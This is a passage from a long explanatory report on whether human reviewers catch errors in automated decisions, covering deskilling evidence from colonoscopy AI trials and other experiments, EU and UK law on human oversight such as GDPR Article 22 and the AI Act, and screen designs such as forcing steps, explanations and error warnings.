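Comparing people who used the aid with people who never had it is important because the second group keeps practising. Suppose two groups of reviewers each catch 55% of errors. One group works with a tool for a year and then catches 50% without it, while the other works unaided and improves to 60%. The first group's rate fell by only 5 percentage points from where it started, but the skilling effect is −10 points because the group is now 10 points below the unaided one.

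Few trials can measure whether long use of automated aids weakens people's own judgement. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people change with repeated use.

### Fewer growths found in Polish colonoscopies

The most discussed evidence of deskilling at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

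Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. The aid marked suspected growths on the screen, but the centres switched it on only on certain days. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

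Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the aid arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the aid, so something else could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera.

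Part of the fall could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period gives way to a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The examinations with AI also raise doubts. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% in unaided examinations before AI was introduced. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such aids raise detection by about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. A change in the patients could have lowered both the rate with AI and the unaided rate after its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier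 trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whom regular use of AI had already made worse.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal". It notes that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, advanced growths tend to be larger, so a less attentive doctor might still see them.

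Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the aid on other days, and may have looked less carefully without it because they had grown used to its help. Budzyń and colleagues propose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They also dismiss ordinary changes over time as an explanation, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That reasoning also makes a rapid loss of skill less likely.

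### No lasting loss in a Norwegian trial

A later trial measured what happened after doctors stopped using an aid altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
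|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the aid's removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect found in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using the aid. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Nature that researchers need to do more work to confirm the phenomenon. Scientific American republished the Nature report as *Is AI ruining our skills?*

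The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling. The trial had no comparison group either, and the inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the aid, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

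Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began using AI. The doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss in that study too. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are.

### Experiments that take the aid away

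Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause, but most test people after only minutes or hours of assistance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some could use an AI assistant that already had the answers, but they lost access to it without warning before the last three problems.

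In the first experiment, participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the assistant helped weak participants avoid exclusion. They therefore repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start. This time, participants who had used the assistant solved 71% and those who had worked alone solved 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant difference.

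In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. The unaided group had also just practised 11 problems, so the results may reflect missed practice more than the loss of an existing skill. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and some participants may have stopped trying.

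In a trial closer to professional work, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Scientific American reports that the assisted engineers then averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. A reviewer needs a similar ability, but the trial tested how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show that using an assistant weakens skills they already have.

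In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask. People's scores with AI also overestimated how well they would later do alone, so an agency cannot judge its staff's unaided ability from their results with a tool.

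Some experiments find no loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which assistance helped people immediately and they showed no detectable loss of skill or learning afterwards.

### A survey about effort

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 office workers who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants described examples of their use and said whether they had thought critically in each case, and whether the AI had made that thinking take more or less effort. The survey did not test anyone's ability, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of lost ability.

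Participants in a survey by Lee and colleagues reported critical thinking in 59% of the 936 examples they gave of using AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less of it, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These are associations between questionnaire answers, and Lee and colleagues say they do not establish a cause. Participants also sometimes confused putting less effort into the task with thinking less critically.

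The survey therefore measures what people report about their own effort while using the AI, and cannot show how well they would think without it. The quoted phrase in 404 Media's headline, *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”*, comes from a summary of Bainbridge's 1983 argument in the paper's introduction and does not describe the survey's results.

### What is missing for police and caseworkers

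No published study appears to have tested how well police analysts, investigators or benefit caseworkers perform without their automated tools after using them for a long time. Some works claim that officials lose skill but do not measure the loss. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024), for example, argues that experienced decision-makers gradually lose the ability to analyse a case in detail on their own, and that newer ones never acquire it.

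*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) offers indirect evidence from the Canadian government's register of its AI systems. Many of the systems turn professional expertise into fixed criteria and workflows, which shifts staff away from reasoning about each case. But the register describes what the systems are meant to do, so it cannot show whether staff have become worse at their jobs.

Field experiments in public services have mostly examined other questions. In *Better Together?* (2025), an algorithm helped child protection workers take in new information about families. The experiment lasted several years, but the long-term effects on workers' competence and recruitment were left to future research. In the Wisconsin court experiment, the researchers found no sign that seeing the tool's advice in some cases affected the judge's decisions in others, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have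 been too weak to detect an effect.

The medical findings apply only partly to face searches. A doctor can perform a colonoscopy with or without AI, but nobody could compare a robber's photograph with millions of police records by hand. The skills at risk in a face search are comparing the candidates the system returns and investigating the match. Ordinary practice may do little to improve comparison, since the passport officers in White and colleagues' study were no more accurate after years of service. Investigative skills, such as finding an alibi or noticing a contradiction in a file, probably depend more on practice, so they may be easier to lose.

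A decline would also be harder to see in a benefit office. The Polish centres had a detection rate from before they introduced the aid, while few agencies know how accurate their caseworkers were before they started using a tool. The colonoscopy studies are a reason to measure that accuracy beforehand, but an agency cannot use them to predict how much skill its own staff will lose.

### How an office can forget

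The best direct example of lost working knowledge involves an automated accounting system, not AI. According to Scientific American, a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used such a system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

An organisation can lose knowledge through staff turnover even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose 20 caseworkers know how to assess a claim without a program, and 15% of them leave each year. About nine will be left after five years (20 × 0.85⁵), and about four after ten. If new staff learn only to process the program's output, eventually nobody will be left to teach them how to assess a claim without it.

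HMRC's Child Benefit checks show why losing experienced judgement matters. Families lost payments after HMRC ran short of experienced staff and judged its employment check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. There is no evidence that automation caused the shortage.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the new tool is better. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. Charlotte Blease, quoted in a post on the health forum HIFA, argues that making doctors keep doing tasks at which AI is consistently better could harm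 patients.

Whether an aid improves detection overall depends on how often people have to work without it. Suppose an aid raises doctors' detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on and lowers their unaided rate by 6. Overall detection rises if they use the aid in more than 43% of examinations (6 ÷ 14). But if the 8 points are measured against the unaided rate after it has fallen, the aid raises detection only 2 points above the original rate, and doctors would have to use it in more than 75% of examinations (6 ÷ 8) for overall detection to rise.

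This argument is weaker for reviewers, because an agency employs them for the cases the system gets wrong. Chehade's colleagues could do without the old skill once better technology had replaced it, but they may have needed it until then. A benefit officer can safely forget how to calculate a debt by hand, but still needs to know that a yearly income total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The fault behind Robodebt was using yearly totals to estimate fortnightly earnings.

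Automated aids can also free time for harder work. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026) argues that AI could take over repetitive tasks such as documentation and scheduling. In a benefit office, the saved time would help staff's judgement only if managers let them spend it on difficult cases instead of giving them more files.

Some aids may preserve or build skill because they make their users do part of the work. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students practised mathematics over four 90-minute sessions with unrestricted access to GPT-4, a large language model. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports that they then scored 17% lower on exams taken without it, but that a version which gave hints and withheld answers eliminated the decline. An aid that prevents a loss of skill does not necessarily teach, however. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors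 found more polyps while the aid was on, but almost none of the gain remained after it was removed, once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor performed each examination.

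## Does a legal duty to have a human reviewer protect people?

A legal duty to have a human reviewer protects people less than it appears to. Most such laws require a person to take part in a decision but do not require anyone to measure whether that person catches errors. The duty can still help in other ways, such as by creating a record of who approved a decision and why. The person affected may need that record to challenge the decision.

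### Why the law separates automated decisions from human ones

People expect public officials to treat similar cases alike and to notice when somebody's circumstances are unusual. These are hard to combine because the first favours fixed rules and the second requires discretion. Programs are good at treating similar cases alike but bad at recognising unusual circumstances. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments like human oversight because it seems to offer both consistency and discretion, with the program making consistent recommendations and a person having the final say.

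Many laws put tighter limits on decisions that a computer makes alone than on decisions that a person makes with its help. The distinction is clear when nobody reviews the output, as when Michigan's MiDAS system issued fraud accusations, or when an officer opens the file and looks for contrary evidence. But an official who approves every flag without reading it may also count as a human decision-maker. The limits on automated decisions may then not apply, even though the claimant is no better off than if the computer had decided alone.

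### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A separate EU directive places similar limits on the police.

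Regulators have tried to stop organisations from using a token reviewer to avoid Article 22. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes 2018 EU guidelines under which a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. The case concerned a person, known as OQ, who could not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, and argued that it had made no decision because the lender had decided whether to grant the loan.

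The court rejected that defence, as the National Law Review explains. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to.

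The reasoning in the SCHUFA case might also apply to public bodies. Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1% of computer-generated profiles, so a court might have treated the profile as the decision. But SCHUFA involved a private contract and two separate organisations, and the court in that case did not say what share of scores someone must follow before their reliance counts as strong.

Like an override rate, an agreement rate would be a poor test, because an agency worried about the ruling could lower it by telling staff to reject more recommendations, including correct ones. A court would learn more from what the reviewer read, how long they had and whether they could have reached a different answer.

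Even when Article 22 applies, the agency may be able to use one of the exceptions. The person affected can then often ask for a human review, but only after the automated decision. Green objects that many people do not know about this right or lack the means to use it, and that the harm continues while they wait for a review.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped this change from a draft compromise.

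### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the problem through the design of the system. Under Article 14, the company that provides a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include many in policing, public benefits and migration. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable reviewers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

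- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also point out that the Act requires the provider to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the office that uses the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the office decides how many files each reviewer gets. Article 26 requires the office to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not set a minimum time for each case.

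Awareness may not help much either. In the simulator experiment, nearly all the pilots acted on a false fire message despite a reminder that they could check other indicators.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator may need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which Laux and Ruschemeier point out is often difficult or impossible to establish. *How to Test for Compliance* suggests approaches ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments.

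*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a kind of checklist that could confirm that the screen has an override button and that the manual mentions automation bias. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch would require an experiment with planted errors.

The Act also covers only AI systems. It would probably not cover a program that simply carries out rules written by people, as Robodebt's averaging did, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

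### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The police are the most obvious users of these systems, so national legislators could remove the second check where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

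An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system. The word "separately" in Article 14 might mean that the second person must not know the first one's answer, but the article does not specify this. In the study by Howard and colleagues, a human verdict influenced volunteers about as much as a computer's did.

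Article 26 also bars police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a retrospective face search. An officer could probably comply by adding a photo line-up, which is what police did before arresting Robert Dillon.

### Postponed until at least December 2027

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the listed uses include law enforcement.

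The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. It also softens a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

A provider that put a type of system on the market before the new date can keep supplying that type without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Until the new duties start, people in the EU must rely mainly on data protection law and their own country's administrative law.

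### The UK's new definition

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". That should include decisions where an official approves flags without reading them. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a government could decide that a very brief check is enough.

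The Act also makes it easier to leave decisions to a computer. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, an organisation can generally use a computer alone if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human review on request.

The government also plans a law on police use of face recognition and similar technologies, and began consulting on it in December 2025. Requiring an officer to confirm each match would add little, because Thames Valley Police say their officers did that before the arrest of Alvi Choudhury. The limits on arrests in Detroit and Indiana are more useful, because police there need other evidence besides a face search and a photo line-up.

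### Conditions that a reviewer needs

In its 2025 report on human oversight, the EDPS lists mistaken assumptions that can make a legal safeguard ineffective. One is that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. Many systems cannot detect cases they can't handle. A duty to review alerts also does not help someone the system should have flagged but didn't.

Effective oversight also depends on the people overseeing a system having the authority to change its results. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

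The EDPS also argues that a decision can still be automated when a person supervises it. In its example, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool's predictions. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone. This is design advice, not an interpretation of the law, and the Durham example includes no figures on how often officers followed wrong predictions.

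The report borrows four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The AI Act covers some of them better than others.

| What a reviewer needs | Where the AI Act deals with it | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A way to intervene | Article 14 | MiDAS, which had no reviewer |
| Information to judge the output | Article 14 | Dutch officials who saw a risk score without reasons |
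| Freedom to disagree | Article 26, which requires authority | Polish clerks whose managers sometimes discouraged or banned overrides |
| An intention to protect the people affected | Neither article | Robodebt staff under pressure to issue large numbers of debt notices |

The last condition is hard to write into a law, and an agency can easily undermine it, for example by setting targets for closed cases.

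### Green's case against the duty

Green argues that these policies have a more basic problem than missing conditions, which is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. The argument is based on a survey of 41 documents from several continents, including 23 laws or bills. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

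Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial systems, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child protection. Discretion helps only if people choose correctly which outputs to override, and the evidence suggests that they usually do not. Green also criticises the documents that call for meaningful involvement, because they do not define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information, but explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

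One of Green's examples is the early use of live face recognition in London, where researchers found that police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. The technology has improved greatly since then, but the finding shows that officers can trust a system even when most of its alerts are wrong.

Green's second argument is that the duty can make matters worse because it makes a bad system look respectable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, despite concerns about its accuracy and fairness. The court relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

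Green finds this reasoning contradictory. If judges are not allowed to let a score change any sentence, they have no reason to use it, and if they are allowed to, the concerns about its accuracy remain. In the court's defense, judges often give some weight to imperfect evidence, which is reasonable if they know how imperfect it is. But they could not work out from a general warning about COMPAS how much weight to give its scores.

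The first argument has stronger support than the second. Experiments with planted errors and studies of bail judges show that reviewers miss many errors and introduce others, though some reviewers, such as the Allegheny screeners, do provide useful oversight. On the second argument, Green shows that officials and courts cite human discretion when they defend a system, but not that they would have rejected the system without it. Michigan launched MiDAS without relying on a human reviewer to make it seem legitimate.

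Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone, and proposes that agencies justify each system publicly before using it.

### Who gets the blame

A duty to have a reviewer can also provide somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

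Green gives the example of a man whom Detroit police arrested because of a false face match. The three companies that supplied the technology blamed the police operators. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said that face recognition had not failed. The force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators because they chose to use or sell such a system.

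The investigators were still responsible for an arrest that further enquiries could have prevented. Someone who had time to check and chose not to should not escape blame because a manager also made a bad decision. Blaming a reviewer is most unfair when they had only two minutes for each file or could not see the reasons for a score.

Blame can also change how people review. If a legal duty made a mistaken approval as blameworthy as a mistaken override, reviewers would have less reason to approve outputs they think are probably wrong. But blame will not help reviewers recognise errors, and it might make them hide the ones they find too late. The EDPS advises organisations to investigate the causes of failures without looking for scapegoats, and to let operators halt a system they suspect is faulty without fear of reprisal.

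### What a duty can still provide

Supporters can accept that reviewers miss errors and still think the duty is useful. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls human oversight an important safeguard but not a "silver bullet", and recommends decision logs, audit trails and accessible appeals alongside it.

If the law requires an official to consider the evidence, and a log shows that the official approved a file five seconds after opening it, the claimant can challenge the decision without proving that the computer was wrong. A court or an auditor can also question a named reviewer, but there was no such person in the Michigan claimants' cases.

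Some of these benefits do not depend on having a reviewer, because a law could also require records, reasons and a right of appeal for fully automated decisions. But appeals cannot replace a check before the decision. Suppose an agency is about to make 1,000 wrong decisions. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents 500. Without a reviewer, if a fifth of the people affected appeal successfully, the agency corrects only 200, and those people may have gone months without money.

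### When uncritical acceptance could be unlawful

Judicial review may give people another way to challenge a decision that an official approved without thinking. The court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and it can do so whether or not a computer was involved. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) identifies several principles of English law that could apply to over-reliance, although the courts had not yet used them this way.

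One legal rule is that officials must not fetter their discretion, which means they must actually use the judgement the law gives them. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 1970 case in which a housing minister refused permission to extract minerals from farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the decision because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague make it. An official who approves whatever a program recommends may have handed the decision to the program in much the same way.

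Officials must also take account of relevant considerations and make reasonable enquiries into the facts. A benefit officer who demands repayment without opening a file that contains the employer's letter might breach both duties. This kind of case would be easier because the claimant could point to the unread letter, and the court would not have to decide whether automation bias was why the officer didn't read it.

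A claimant would find it harder to prove that an entire office had stopped using its judgement. Officials rarely admit that they follow the computer, so the claimant would probably need data on how often they depart from it. Kazim and Tomlinson warn that the government may not collect such data in enough detail, or publish it.

In judicial review, courts also assess whether an official considered the file properly, not what share of errors the official catches, so a careful official may have acted lawfully despite missing some errors. Approving 1,000 flags unread may be unlawful even if every flag was right, but if a claimant wins, the court will usually send the decision back to the public body, which can look at the file properly and reach the same result. Claimants must normally start a case within three months, and someone who does not know that a program recommended the decision is unlikely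 to argue that the official failed to consider it properly.

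## Which screens and working procedures make reviewers check?

Reviewers catch more errors when they have to think about a case before they see the system's answer, or when the screen makes errors quick to spot. In experiments, telling them to check carefully has usually helped less. The laws on human review leave most of these choices to the company that builds the system and the agency that uses it.

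### Deciding before seeing the output

A forcing step makes people think about a case as they decide it. It may be a checklist, a pause, or a rule that they record their own answer before seeing the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence from clinics that such steps improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias does. They also tested three forcing steps with 199 online participants.

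Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI misread a quarter of the photographs and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either. There were also rounds without any AI. These are the results for picking the ingredient to replace:

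| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All photographs: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on these photographs than they would have without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants also rejected more of the AI's good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with a plain explanation and 67% with a forcing step. That trade-off is reasonable for an agency if wrongly accepting an output does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

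The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first works better than waiting.

The evidence is mixed for Buçinca and colleagues' report that people disliked the most effective designs. Participants found the forcing steps more complex. Their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less, though noticing the errors, rather than the design, may have put them off.

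Forcing steps may also have helped some people more than others. The researchers divided participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it more, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57% with a forcing step. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient. The difference between the groups was clearer when they also had to find the best replacement, because only the first group did significantly better at this with a forcing step.

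People who answer first can still abandon a correct answer. Participants in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment always answered first, but gave up a third of their correct guesses when the system was wrong. If officers have only two minutes for each flag, a 30-second wait would also take a quarter of their review time unless they read the file while waiting. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only where they are likely to improve the decision, but an agency would first need a way to predict those cases.

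In a benefit office, an officer often opens a file because the system flagged it, and so knows the system's answer before reading the file. The office could mix unflagged files with flagged ones and hide the flag until the officer has recorded a view. This is an untested suggestion, and officers would have to read more files.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can make a system's wrong outputs more convincing, even though they should help reviewers see where it went wrong. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. One reason may be that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. Another may be that checking the explanation can take as much effort as doing the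 task.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help when they save effort. Online participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

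Highlighting the suggested path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in the small or medium ones. Following a line through a large maze is much easier than searching for the way out, while a small maze is easy to solve anyway. A written path ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because participants had to trace it on the maze themselves. In a small exploratory test, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion.

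Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. But the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no meaningful effect, perhaps because only the most accurate tenth of participants could win it.

These results fit the earlier example in which a ten-minute check saved a selfish reviewer only 36 seconds on average. Suppose a benefit officer's screen showed the name and date of birth on the wage record beside the claimant's. If this cut the check to 30 seconds and the officer caught just as many errors, even a selfish officer would have a reason to check.

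Mazes suit explanations unusually well because a reviewer can check whether a path crosses a wall. A risk score allows no such definite check. A list of the factors that raised a family's score might expose a false entry, but it cannot show whether the prediction is right. Lumbroso describes research by Chen and colleagues in which showing people the influential factors did not help them tell good advice from bad, while explanations based on examples improved their decisions. Kim and colleagues found that people were better at judging language models' answers when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

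### Warnings about errors and less condensed data

A warning that the system makes mistakes is easy to add, but it may change how reviewers work without affecting their decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

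One group read a warning that similar systems make errors and that they needed to check all the relevant information.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 |
| Rating of their own decisions (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 |

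The warned group checked more on some measures, but the differences in correct choices could be due to chance. Its members still thought they had decided better. A warning that makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate could do harm. However, the group without the warning already chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. Participants who opened more pages chose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both.

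Kupfer and colleagues also varied the dashboard, showing some participants a single percentage for each applicant's suitability and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Separate ratings should make checking easier because a reviewer can compare a high rating for education with the applicant's degree. People who saw the single percentage spent less time on that page. Kupfer and colleagues recommend less condensed data, but three ratings take longer to read than one, so the extra time spent on separate ratings does not show that people checked more.

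### Training, accountability and crews

Training works better when it describes the errors people make than when it only tells them to check. In the flight experiment that compared pairs with individuals, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the automated aid's directions against the gauges and the map, a second learned that they had to, and a third also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

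The aid gave six wrong directions. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of them, compared with 3.84 for those who knew only that they could check. Neither telling students that they must check nor adding the word "Verify" to each direction on the screen significantly reduced the number.

None of the training reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Trained people can question a direction that the aid gives, but when it fails to announce an event, they have no direction to question. The students also flew soon after their training, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

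Having a partner reduced neither kind of error. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems. The multiplication may have distracted the second student. But Skitka also cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In a related NASA study, professional pilots flying in pairs made automation errors, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

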